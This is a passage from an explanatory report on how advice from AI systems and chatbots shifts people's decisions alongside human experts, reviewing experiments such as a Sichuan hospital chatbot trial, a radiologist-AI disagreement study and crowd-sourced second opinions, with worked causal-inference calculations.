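Liu and Sinchaisri estimated weights for two advisers in their forecasting game, which 69 people played online for a university course assignment. Participants acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. The game presented advice as coming from an "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), a "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. Liu and Sinchaisri had set all the numbers in advance, so no working AI or real expert took part.

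| Advice on screen | Own forecast | Enterprise AI | Personal AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.35 | 0.65 | | |
| Personal AI | 0.45 | | 0.55 | |
| Human expert | 0.45 | | | 0.55 |
| Both AIs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 | |

Participants gave the enterprise AI a weight of 0.65 when it was their only adviser and 0.37 when they also saw the personal AI. The total weight on advice was 0.65 in both cases, so the personal AI's weight appears to have come entirely from the enterprise AI's share. If participants had combined the sources in proportion to the trust implied by the single-adviser rounds, they would have put about 0.25 on their own forecast when they saw both AIs, rather than 0.35. This difference may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the enterprise AI's weight as the only adviser runs from 0.42 to 0.79.

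The results do not show whether people trusted the AIs more than the human expert. When Liu and Sinchaisri calculated each participant's average weight of advice, they got 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert, which reverses the order in the table. The table's method counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast, while the average counts rounds more evenly. None of the differences between the averages was statistically significant.

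No round paired the human expert with an AI, so it is unclear how much the weight of 0.55 might fall if an AI also advised. All participants also saw the same sources on the same tasks in the same order, so a source could have received more weight because its two tasks were harder.

In the ten rounds where participants needed a code to see the personal AI's recommendation, the enterprise AI's advice stayed on screen. Liu and Sinchaisri recorded how many participants tried to get the personal AI's advice and how many succeeded.

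| Code and time limit | Tried to get the advice | Obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 characters, 10 seconds | 53.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 characters, 10 seconds | 49.3% | 43.5% |
| 8 characters, 10 seconds | 45.7% | 39.9% |
| 10 characters, 10 seconds | 42.8% | 29.7% |
| 10 characters, 8 seconds | 42.0% | 19.6% |

When the time limit fell from ten seconds to eight, almost as many participants tried to get the advice, but a third fewer succeeded. A low consultation rate can therefore reflect difficulty getting the advice as well as lack of interest. If the personal AI's weight of 0.28 applied to everyone who obtained its advice, its average weight across all rounds would be about 0.14 with the easiest code and 0.05 with the hardest.

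Liu and Sinchaisri also used the game to test whether one adviser's error could cancel out another's. In some rounds, they set the enterprise AI's number as far from the correct answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so averaging the two would give the correct answer. Participants missed by 24.9 units on average, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise AI's advice was unadjusted, a difference that could be due to chance. Offsetting the personal AI's error did not eliminate participants' errors because they also kept part of their own first forecast.

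### When a radiologist and an AI disagree

In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) gave people advice attributed to both an AI and a human expert. They asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Participants read the results in a medical report and in a transcript of a follow-up conversation, then chose between a repeat scan in six months and immediate further imaging.

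Each participant saw one of four versions, chosen at random. In three of them, the radiologist described a 7-millimetre nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and recommended waiting six months. One of the three had no AI opinion, one had an AI that agreed, and one had an AI that measured the nodule at 9 millimetres, put the risk at 5–15% and recommended immediate imaging. The fourth version swapped the two opinions, so the radiologist recommended immediate imaging and the AI recommended waiting.

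| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Participants who followed the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 63.0% |
| Wait | Wait | 63.3% |
| Wait | Immediate imaging | 47.9% |
| Immediate imaging | Wait | 64.5% |

The share of participants who followed the radiologist fell only when the AI reported a higher risk. Their average agreement with the radiologist's recommendation was also lowest in that version, at 4.01 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.55 to 4.63 in the others.

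The radiologist's advice is the same in the first three rows, so comparing them directly measures the AI's marginal influence. An AI that agreed with the radiologist had almost no effect, while one that recommended immediate imaging lowered the share who followed the radiologist by 15 points.

The last row has no such comparison, because nobody saw a radiologist recommend immediate imaging without an AI opinion. If 80% of people would have followed that recommendation on its own, the AI's reassurance also reduced the share who followed the radiologist by about 15 points. If 64% would have followed it, the reassurance had no effect. The direction of the disagreement clearly affected how many people followed the radiologist, but the experiment doesn't show that a reassuring AI has less influence than an alarming one.

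Rearranging the results by the share who chose immediate imaging makes it possible to compare the two advisers.

| | AI advises waiting | AI advises immediate imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist advises waiting | 36.7% | 52.1% |
| Radiologist advises immediate imaging | 64.5% | Not tested |

Changing only the AI's advice from waiting to immediate imaging, while the radiologist still advised waiting, raised the share of people who chose imaging immediately by 15 points. Changing only the radiologist's advice raised it by 28, so the AI had over half as much influence as the radiologist. To calculate the interaction, researchers would also need to know how many people choose immediate imaging when both advisers recommend it.

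Many participants wanted more testing whatever the advisers recommended. When only the radiologist gave advice, 37% rejected the recommendation to wait. About 40% of the sample were "medical maximizers", people who generally prefer to do everything possible. They disagreed more strongly than people with moderate preferences when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI. This fits the finding that people favor the adviser whose opinion is closer to their own, so an AI's influence may depend on whether it recommends what patients already want.

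Participants imagined a medical decision, and the AI was a diagnostic tool in the radiologist's report rather than an assistant the patient had chosen to ask. The script also held the radiologist's recommendation constant, so the 15 points measure the AI's influence when the expert's advice doesn't change. A radiologist who could discuss the AI's finding with the patient might make the number larger or smaller.

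### Does a second opinion weaken the AI's influence?

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested the effect of adding human advice to an AI's advice. In their first experiment, 428 people recruited online decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw predictions from an AI that classified 15 of the reviews correctly. Three of the four groups also saw judgments by other crowd workers, which matched the AI's predictions on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

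People in all three groups matched the AI less often than people who saw only the AI, and the drop was largest where the workers disagreed with the AI most. They rejected more of the AI's mistakes but also more of its correct answers, and their accuracy did not change significantly. According to the regression results, a typical person matched a correct AI 87% of the time without a second opinion, and 67% to 73% of the time when the other worker disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, a typical person matched it 79% of the time without a second opinion, and 49% to 59% of the time when the other worker disagreed. A second opinion that agreed with the AI did not make people more likely to follow the AI.

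These drops do not measure how much marginal influence the AI lost. In the invented patient example, a doctor's objection halves the share of people who follow the assistant but cuts the assistant's marginal influence by only a third. To calculate the AI's marginal influence, Lu and colleagues would have needed groups without the AI.

In a second experiment with 516 people, some participants learned that the second opinion came from another worker, and others learned that it came from a different AI. The stated source made no significant difference. That result may not extend to experts, because an anonymous crowd worker has no special authority on film reviews. The source did matter in the radiologist experiment. When the radiologist and the AI disagreed about whether to wait or do immediate imaging, participants chose immediate imaging 64.5% of the time if the radiologist had recommended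 it and 52.1% of the time if the AI had.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, a control group saw only the AI's advice, while the other participants could also request a second opinion. Having the option still made people less likely to follow the AI, including when it was right. An exploratory analysis looked at those who requested at least one opinion. They too saw the AI's advice, but when the other workers usually agreed with it, they followed fewer of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers.

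Agreement between advisers had a larger effect in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), although all the advisers were AIs. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 yes-or-no predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want to see a date again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

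Predictions were more accurate with three AIs than with one for income and dating, but not for reoffending, and five AIs brought no further gain. Income predictions, for instance, were 70.6% correct with one AI and 73.7% correct with three. Whether the AIs agreed made more difference than how many there were. The table shows how often participants switched to the answer given by the AI, or by most of the AIs, after initially disagreeing with it.

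| Prediction | One AI | Three AIs, one dissenting | Three AIs, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 44% | 84% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 28% | 56% |
| Dating | 43% | 35% | 63% |

A unanimous panel could also persuade people to give up correct answers. When the majority was wrong about someone's income, participants who started with the right answer kept it 60% of the time if one AI dissented, but only 21% of the time if all three AIs agreed.

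Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned the number of AIs but not whether they agreed, which depended on the case, so some of the extra switching may have happened because panels were more often unanimous when the evidence was clearer. The higher switching rates seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that agreement added nothing. The difference may arise because Lu and colleagues' participants already followed a correct AI 87% of the time, which left little room for an increase, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba looked specifically at people who had first given a different answer.

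These results suggest that when a patient disagrees with both an assistant and a doctor, the two could be much more persuasive together than either alone. In that situation, it is also impossible to estimate how much weight the patient gives each one. Another 88 participants saw three AIs presented in a more human-like way, but on average this did not change their tendency to conform. This is weak evidence about doctors, because a human-like AI still lacks a doctor's qualifications and relationship with the patient.

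### How an AI's opinion affects trust in the expert

An AI may also influence a decision by changing how much people trust the human adviser. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 135 US adults who discussed stress with "Dr. Alex" in an online therapy session. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioral therapy and offered to ask an AI assistant, CareBot, for a second opinion. CareBot then agreed or disagreed.

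Disagreement made participants more uncertain about the medical advice, which lowered their trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier. Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, instead links the impression of laziness to disagreement. Dr. Alex was also a chatbot, so these effects depended on how human the doctor seemed. The researchers considered it impractical to have human doctors give every participant a consistent session.

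The radiologist experiment found a similar loss of trust. Participants rated the radiologist 7.45 out of 10 when there was no AI opinion and 6.82 when the AI's opinion indicated more risk. An AI that disagrees may therefore reduce wE as well as receive its own weight. If the loss of trust lasts, it could also affect later decisions that the patient makes without consulting an AI.

### How close the experiments come to an AI and a real expert

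None of these experiments paired an AI with a real expert who advised the participants. Each approximates a different part of that situation.

| Experiment | Source of the AI advice | Source of the human advice | Both advised the same person on the same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sinchaisri | Preset numbers | Preset numbers with an expert's label | No |
| Madanay and colleagues | Written scenario | Written scenario with a radiologist | Yes |
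| Lu and colleagues | Working AI model | Real judgments by crowd workers | Yes |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Working AI models | None | No |
| Chen, Sun and colleagues | Simulated AI assistant | Chatbot playing a doctor | Yes |

Madanay and colleagues ran the only experiment here that estimates an AI's marginal influence when an expert also gives advice. They measured a decision with and without the AI while keeping the expert's advice the same. Lu and colleagues used real people's opinions, but those people had formed them beforehand and could not respond to the AI or the participant.

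## What happens when patients consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor?

In the summer of 2025, Chen and colleagues gave randomly chosen hospital patients in Sichuan province, China, access to a chatbot before their appointments. Because the patients then saw real doctors, the experiment comes much closer than the laboratory studies to measuring an assistant's marginal influence in everyday life.

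### Two rounds of randomization

Patients at this hospital book directly with specialists, without a family doctor to guide them. A consultation lasts about nine minutes. Most patients come from rural areas, and 44% of those in the experiment were farmers. The researchers expected that few of them already used AI.

A startup built the chatbot on a general-purpose language model. Patients offered the chatbot received a link right after booking online, on average about a day before the visit. They could describe their symptoms and ask questions, and they saw an on-screen reminder that the chatbot did not replace a doctor.

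The researchers first randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. They then offered the chatbot for a random half of the online bookings with exposed doctors, and for none of the bookings with unexposed doctors. The experiment ran from June 2 to July 3. It excluded children. It also excluded patients who came without an online booking, who account for about a third of outpatient visits.

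| Group | Patient offered the chatbot? | Doctor also sees patients with the chatbot? | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | Yes | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | No | Yes | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | No | No | 6,010 |

Comparing the offered group with the control group gives the effect of the offer. Both groups saw the same doctors, so differences between doctors cannot explain the result.

Comparing the control group with the unexposed group tests for spillover. Neither group had the chatbot, but the control patients' doctors had also seen patients who did. Suppose seeing those patients lowered the doctors' prescribing rate for everyone by 2 percentage points. The rate would fall by 2 points in both the offered and control groups, so comparing them would miss that part of the chatbot's influence. Comparing the offered group with the unexposed group would include it.

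### What the chatbot advised

Chen and colleagues analysed 1,192 messages from patients and the chatbot's replies. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked about their cause. The chatbot usually introduced the subjects of medication and tests. It mentioned medication in 59% of its replies and tests in 58%, while patients mentioned general medication in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%.

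The researchers used another AI model, GPT-4o, to classify whether each reply recommended a test or treatment and whether it added a caution, such as a warning about side effects.

| Subject | Recommended without caution | Recommended with caution | Cautioned only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| General medication | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
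| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |

The classification rules may account for some of the gap. A reply counted as recommending a test if it listed the test with its purpose, but advice to ask a doctor whether to take a medicine did not count as recommending the medicine. The rules can hardly explain, however, why about 70% of the replies on general medication contained a caution, compared with 3% of those on tests.

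Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability. A company could be sued if its chatbot recommends a harmful drug, while patients and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. The researchers also sent patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions, but recommended medication without caution in 10% to 56% of mentions, depending on the model. A hospital that chose a different model might therefore have given its patients noticeably different advice about medicines.

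### What changed when patients got the offer

Patients offered the chatbot received fewer prescriptions and more tests. The table gives the intent-to-treat effects, which compare everyone offered the chatbot, whether or not they used it, with everyone in the control group. The intervals are calculated from the rounded standard errors.

| Outcome of the visit | Average rate | Effect of the offer | Approximate 95% interval |
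|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −5.8 to −3.4 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −3.6 to −0.8 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −2.7 to −0.3 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +1.1 to +4.3 |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −2.6 to +0.2 |

Some patients had the chatbot for one visit but not another, so its advice could have affected a later visit in the control group. When the researchers kept only each patient's first visit, prescribing fell by 3.7 points and testing rose by 3.6. The effect on antibiotics was no longer statistically significant.

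The changes match the direction of the chatbot's advice, which suggests that its content mattered. The experiment does not prove this, because the researchers randomized access to the chatbot, not its recommendations. Greubel and colleagues randomized the recommendation in their investment experiment, and people's choices changed with it. A hospital could do the same by randomly assigning patients to chatbots that warn more or less strongly against medicines.

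It is unclear whether patients were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been needed. The extra tests could have found real illnesses or wasted patients' time and money. The experiment's closest measure of health was the rate of return visits, which fell slightly. But the fall may be due to chance, and patients who feel reassured may stay away even if they haven't recovered.

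The offer did not detectably change total spending. The estimated effect was a decrease of about 0.5 yuan per visit, from an average of 206 yuan, with a margin of error of about 14 yuan, so the offer is unlikely to have changed total spending on these visits by more than about 7% in either direction. Patients who got the offer spent less on medicines and more on tests, though the increase for tests could be due to chance.

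### From the effect of the offer to the effect of use

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits in the offered group, or 17.1%. If the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it, the whole 4.6-point fall in prescribing must come from that 17.1%. The effect among them is then:

complier effect = effect of the offer / increase in use caused by the offer = 4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 points

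This reverses the calculation in the invented patient example, which went from a 20-point effect among users to a 3.4-point change in the group average.

The same division gives an increase of 16 points in testing. Both figures are much less certain than the effects of the offer, because dividing by 0.171 also multiplies the margin of error by almost six. The 95% interval for prescribing is a fall of about 19 to 34 points. For total spending, the margin of error among users is about 84 yuan, or 40% of the average bill, so the chatbot could have considerably changed how much its users spent.

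The calculation requires four assumptions:

- The offer was random. The offered and control groups were similar in age, sex, occupation and how far ahead they booked, as they should be if the randomization worked.
- The offer did not put anyone off using the chatbot. This holds automatically, because control patients had no access to it. It also means that everyone who used the chatbot did so because of the offer.
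- One patient's offer did not affect another patient's treatment. The comparison with unexposed doctors tests part of this assumption.
- The offer affected treatment only through use of the chatbot. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and it is the hardest of the four to defend here.

Even if all four hold, the 27 points apply only to patients who used the chatbot. These patients were more often young, male, employed and visiting the hospital for the first time. The other 83% might have responded more or less strongly if they had used it, and we cannot determine which from the experiment.

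The 27 points also depend on what users would otherwise have done. Doctors in the unexposed group guessed that 16% of their patients had used AI before their visits. If that guess is roughly right, some control patients had consulted other chatbots, and the experiment partly compared one AI with another.

### Could the offer alone have changed treatment?

Along with the link, the hospital sent patients a separate message encouraging them to use the chatbot before their visit. Someone who ignored the link might still have taken the message as a hint to prepare and written down questions or asked a relative about side effects. The effect of the offer would then include changes among people who never opened the chatbot.

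If the offer alone lowered prescribing by 1 point among all patients who received it, chatbot use would account for only the remaining 3.6 points, and the effect of use would be 3.6 / 0.171, or about 21 points. If the offer alone lowered prescribing by 2 points, the effect of use would be about 15 points. Each point due to the offer lowers the estimate for users by almost 6 points. If the offer alone raised prescribing, each point would raise the estimate by the same amount.

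The pattern of results is some evidence that the offer alone did not have a large effect. The chatbot's replies gave patients reasons to avoid traditional Chinese medicine and to want more tests, which a general reminder to prepare would not obviously do. However, the message could have prompted some patients to open a different chatbot, which might have given similar advice, since the six models the researchers tested also favored tests over medicines.

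The size of the effect is another reason for caution. More than 80% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. For the 27-point estimate to be right, these brief exchanges must often have determined whether a patient left with a prescription.

The hospital could test the assumption directly by sending another randomly chosen group a message encouraging them to prepare, without a chatbot. Any difference between this group and the control group would come from the message.

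The second test needs no new experiment. Use of the chatbot fell by 5 or 6 points for every ten years of age, so hardly any patients in their late seventies would have used it. If the offer still changed prescribing among the oldest patients, it must have worked through something other than the chatbot. Finding no change would be less informative, because older people may also pay less attention to the message, and there may be too few of them to detect a 1-point change.

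### Which doctors changed their decisions

After the experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the doctors whether medical knowledge that patients get elsewhere is helpful and whether patients should closely follow their doctor's recommendations. The table shows the effect of the offer for doctors with different views.

| Doctor's view | Change in prescribing | Change in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' outside knowledge is "very helpful" | −10.4 points | +9.4 points |
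| Any other answer | −3.5 points | +0.7 points |
| Strongly agrees that patients should closely follow recommendations | −3.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Does not strongly agree | −6.8 points | +4.6 points |

The increase in testing came mostly from doctors who valued what patients had learned elsewhere. Judging from the averages, these doctors handled only about a fifth of the visits. Chen and colleagues describe the effects as largely absent among doctors who emphasize their authority, but these doctors' prescribing still fell by about 3 points.

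Prescribing also fell more among doctors who had prescribed a lot before the experiment. The offer reduced prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine by 2.8 points among doctors who had prescribed it more than was typical in their department, and by 0.5 points among the rest. For antibiotics, the reductions were 2.2 and 0.3 points.

Nobody randomized the doctors' attitudes, so these are examples of effect modification and do not show that making a doctor more open would increase the chatbot's influence. The doctors also answered the questions after the experiment, so some may have come to value patients' outside knowledge because they had just met several well-prepared patients.

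The results do not show whether the patient or the doctor changed the decision. Patients offered the chatbot were as likely as others to attend their appointment, buy the medicines the doctor prescribed and complete the tests the doctor ordered. The change therefore took place in the consultation, where patients may have asked for fewer medicines or described their symptoms in a way that led the doctor to a different conclusion. Doctors may also have ordered more tests to protect themselves from complaints by better-informed patients. Chen and colleagues consider this less likely because testing rose most among doctors who welcomed patients' knowledge, but they could not separate the explanations without further assumptions or a different experiment.

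### Did the effect reach other patients?

Control patients received about the same treatment as patients of unexposed doctors, so there was no sign of spillover. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, by contrast, spillover arises because the adviser doesn't know who consulted the AI. In Sichuan, 81% of surveyed patients who said they had used the chatbot also said they had told their doctor, and doctors who know which patients used it can respond to those patients alone.

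The test would also have missed a small spillover, such as half a percentage point. With about 6,000 visits in each group, the margin of error for the difference in prescribing is at least 1.2 points, and wider after allowing for differences between doctors. The 998 visits average between eight and nine per exposed doctor over the month, out of about 100 booked online, which may be too few to change a doctor's habits. Spillovers could be larger where most patients consult an AI.

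Unexposed doctors might also have learned from exposed colleagues, which would have hidden a spillover. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely because doctors see patients in separate rooms and the unexposed doctors' prescribing stayed stable.

### Did the effect last?

The difference between exposed and unexposed doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended, which suggests that the doctors had been responding to particular patients rather than changing their general approach.

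There is weak evidence that patients changed. The researchers followed the same patients from October to December 2025, when the chatbot links no longer worked. About 46% of patients came back in that period, at similar rates in the offered and control groups. Prescribing no longer differed between the groups, but patients in the offered group were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test, down from 3.6 points at their first visit during the experiment. The 1.6-point difference could plausibly be due to chance.

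If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Patients may have remembered the advice and gone on asking for tests, or the experience may have led them to consult other chatbots. In the second case, the later effect would come partly from new advice.

### What patients and doctors reported

The hospital also surveyed patients on the day of the visit or the day after. Among those offered the chatbot, 84.5% said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% in the other two groups. The difference from the control group was 4.1 percentage points after adjustment for patients' characteristics and which doctor they saw. Patients offered the chatbot were also less likely to call communication with the doctor "very smooth".

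Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the rate was lower in the offered group (11.0%) than in the control group (13.5%). The people who answered may therefore differ between the groups, even though the researchers randomized the offer. To match the control group's response rate, the offered group would have needed about 150 more answers. If all 150 people had intended to comply fully, the share of the offered group's respondents who intended to do so would have risen to about 87%. That is still below 90%, but the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

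The result is also hard to reconcile with how few people used the chatbot. If respondents used it at the same 17.1% rate as everyone else, and only users changed their minds, a 4.1-point difference would mean a 24-point drop among users. Yet the hospital's records show no change in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Respondents may have used the chatbot more than other patients did, or the survey may exaggerate the effect. People may also say they will comply less and then behave as before.

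Of the 179 doctors, 171 answered a separate survey. Exposed doctors were somewhat more likely than unexposed doctors to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly and that communication was very smooth, but less likely to call patients very compliant. With so few doctors, these differences are only suggestive. The doctors' view of communication was the opposite of the patients', possibly because patients who had consulted the chatbot expected more of the doctor.

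### A trial in which the doctor also saw the chatbot's report

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a similar trial at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The analysis covered 2,069 participants, who saw 111 specialists. PreA asked about symptoms and medical history, then wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests for the specialist to read before the consultation.

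Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. But the researchers detected no change in doctors' decisions. The doctors' clinical notes did not differ significantly between the two groups in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

The chatbots' different purposes may explain the contrast with Sichuan. PreA collected information for the doctor, while the Sichuan chatbot gave patients advice that often warned them against medicines. The studies also measured different outcomes. Chen and colleagues counted prescriptions and test orders, while Tao and colleagues compared written notes. In a sample of visits with PreA, roughly a quarter to a third of the notes on history, diagnosis or tests were blank, so comparing them could miss some changes in what doctors decided.

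In the same sample, PreA's report and the doctor's notes agreed on the diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases. Comparison with the group that did not use PreA suggests that most of the doctors would have reached similar conclusions anyway. Without that comparison, the agreement could look like strong influence, since the doctors had read the report first.

Patients' experience also differed between the trials. Patients who used PreA alone rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, and those who did not use it rated it 3.44. In the Sichuan trial, patients who used the chatbot found communication slightly less smooth than those who did not. PreA may have helped because it gave the doctor and the patient the same information. But patients in both trials knew whether they had a chatbot, which could have influenced their ratings.

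### Asking doctors whether the chatbot changed their behavior

Google has tested its medical AI system, AMIE, at a primary care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. AMIE discussed possible diagnoses with them, and the clinic sent each conversation to the patient's doctor.

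The study had no control group, so the researchers asked the doctors whether the chat might have changed what they did. In 57% of the 44 surveys from doctors who had been able to review the conversation, the doctor answered "definitely" or "probably" yes. In another 25%, the doctor could not decide or did not answer. The doctors had to imagine what they would have done otherwise, as did people answering the Gallup and West Health question about skipped visits. In the PreA trial, 65% of doctors called the chatbot useful for their clinical decisions, but the randomized comparison found no change in those decisions. The 57% may therefore reflect how useful doctors found AMIE more than how often it changed a patient's treatment.

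### Where many patients already use AI

The Sichuan result may not carry over to places where AI is already common. Suppose 60% of patients at another hospital would consult a chatbot anyway, and an offer from the hospital raises this to 65%. If consulting a chatbot still lowered prescribing by 27 points, the offer would lower it by only 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 points. This small effect could make AI seem unimportant, even though it was influencing the treatment of most patients. The complier effect would describe just the 5% who consult a chatbot only because their hospital offers one, and they may differ from other patients.

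*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 5,960 US adults in Google's health app to one of two chatbots built on the same underlying model. One led users step by step through preparing for a doctor's visit. The other had minimal instructions and was meant to resemble an ordinary chatbot. Afterward, 73.8% of respondents with the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the others. Because both groups had a chatbot, this difference measures the benefit of the structure but not the influence of consulting a chatbot at all.

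The trial also shows why the Sichuan researchers analysed everyone who got the offer. Of the 5,960 people, 1,656 started using their chatbot, and Tan and colleagues excluded conversations that were empty, unrelated to health or outside the study's rules. They kept 46% of conversations with the structured chatbot and 37% of those with the ordinary one. The two groups in the final comparison may therefore have differed before they answered any questions. For example, 35% of the conversations with the structured chatbot were about visits to specialists, compared with 23% of those with the ordinary one.

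The researchers did not measure what the doctors decided. They invited participants to a follow-up survey after 14 days, but only 59 respondents had seen a clinician by then, 13 of them from the group with the ordinary chatbot.

In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (February 2026), Schaekermann and Chen announced plans for a US trial that would compare Google's AI with standard practice in online medical appointments. Some patients in the standard-practice group will probably consult a chatbot on their own, as many US adults already do. Unless the researchers record chatbot use in both groups, they will not be able to tell whether a small difference between the groups means that AI has little influence or that both groups were using it.

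## How does the assistant's influence pass through the human expert?

An assistant can change a client's decision by changing what the expert does, as well as by persuading the client. This can happen in four ways:

- The expert uses AI when forming their advice.
- The client tells the expert what the assistant recommended.
- The expert changes their advice or effort because clients use assistants.
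- The assistant's advice leads someone to see an expert, or to skip the visit.

### Direct and indirect effects

The assistant's direct effect is the change in the decision when the expert's advice stays as it would have been without the assistant. The indirect effect is the additional change caused by the expert's response. In the patient example, 5% of patients stop without the assistant. With it, 25% stop if every doctor still objects, and 30% stop if a fifth of the doctors drop the objection. The direct effect is therefore 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 5. If the doctors instead argue back until only 5% stop, the total effect is zero and the indirect effect is −20 points.

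The split depends on which change we count first. Suppose again that a fifth of the doctors dropped their objection, but that the patients never got the assistant's advice. A fifth of the patients would have a 20% chance of stopping and the rest a 5% chance, so 8% would stop overall. In this order, the doctors' response accounts for 3 points and the assistant's own persuasion for 22. The total is still 25 points, and the split changes only because the effect of the assistant's advice depends on whether the doctor objects.

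### Why adjusting for the expert's advice can mislead

Comparing patients whose doctors gave the same advice can give the wrong estimate of the assistant's direct effect, even if researchers randomized access to the assistant. A regression that controls for the doctor's advice makes roughly this comparison, so it can also be wrong.

Suppose each group in the trial has 100 patients, 20 of them with severe side effects. The table shows how many would stop if every doctor objected.

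| Patients | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with severe side effects | 5 (25%) | 9 (45%) |
| 80 with mild side effects | 0 (0%) | 16 (20%) |
| All 100 | 5 (5%) | 25 (25%) |

The direct effect is 20 points for both kinds of patient. Suppose that patients with severe side effects describe them better after consulting the assistant, and their doctors drop the objection. In the assistant group, doctors still object only for the 80 patients with mild side effects, and 20% of those patients stop. In the other group, all 100 doctors object and 5% of patients stop. The regression gives a direct effect of 15 points instead of 20 because the patients most inclined to stop are missing from the assistant group's side of the comparison.

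The same method can also show an effect where there is none. If the assistant persuaded nobody directly, none of the 80 patients with mild side effects would stop, compared with 5% of the other group. The assistant would then appear to lower the share of patients who stop by 5 percentage points.

Randomization made the two groups alike at the start, but the doctors' responses then sorted the patients in one of them. If the researchers had recorded the severity of side effects beforehand, they could compare patients with mild side effects in both groups and recover the 20 points. But they would need to record everything that affects both the doctor's advice and the patient's decision, including how forcefully each patient argues. Leaving the doctor's advice out of the regression avoids this problem but gives the total effect.

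### What randomizing both stages would add

Researchers could also randomize whether the expert learns what the assistant recommended. One group of patients would have no assistant, a second would use it privately, and a third would use it and have the conversation sent to the doctor. In the example, 5%, 25% and 30% of these groups would stop, so the direct effect would be 20 percentage points and the indirect effect 5. This works only if patients in the second group don't tell the doctor about the assistant. Most surveyed chatbot users in the Sichuan experiment said they had mentioned it.

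Scripting the expert's advice in a laboratory would also reveal the interaction. But to estimate the indirect effect, researchers need to know how real experts respond to the assistant, and for which clients.

Suppose a scripted experiment shows that, among patients who use the assistant, dropping the doctor's objection raises the chance of stopping by 25 points on average. If a fifth of real doctors would drop the objection, multiplying the two figures gives an indirect effect of 5 points. But suppose the effect is 40 points for patients whose doctors would drop it and about 21 for everyone else. The average is still 25, while the true indirect effect is 8 points. Randomizing both stages measures the average effect of the doctor's advice, which may differ from its effect on patients whose doctors would drop the objection.

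### When the expert uses AI

Clients may receive an AI's opinion without knowing it if their expert consulted the AI first. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied such advice at one of Germany's largest savings banks. In 2021 they trained a forecasting model, rather than a conversational assistant, to predict whether borrowers would repay personal loans. Its predictions were correct for 73% of the loans used to test it.

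Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and then assessed the loans again. The ratings changed their advice, but in 30% of cases the bankers still disagreed with the AI about whether to invest. Their final recommendations were about as accurate as the AI's.

Yang and colleagues then recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. For each of ten loans, each customer had 100 euros to invest or keep, and decided once before and once after receiving advice. The researchers randomly assigned the source of the advice. A lottery determined who received a real payout.

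| What customers heard about the source | Actual source | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | The AI | 45 |
| A banker working with an AI | Bankers who had seen the AI's ratings | 42 |
| A banker | Bankers who had seen the AI's ratings | 43 |

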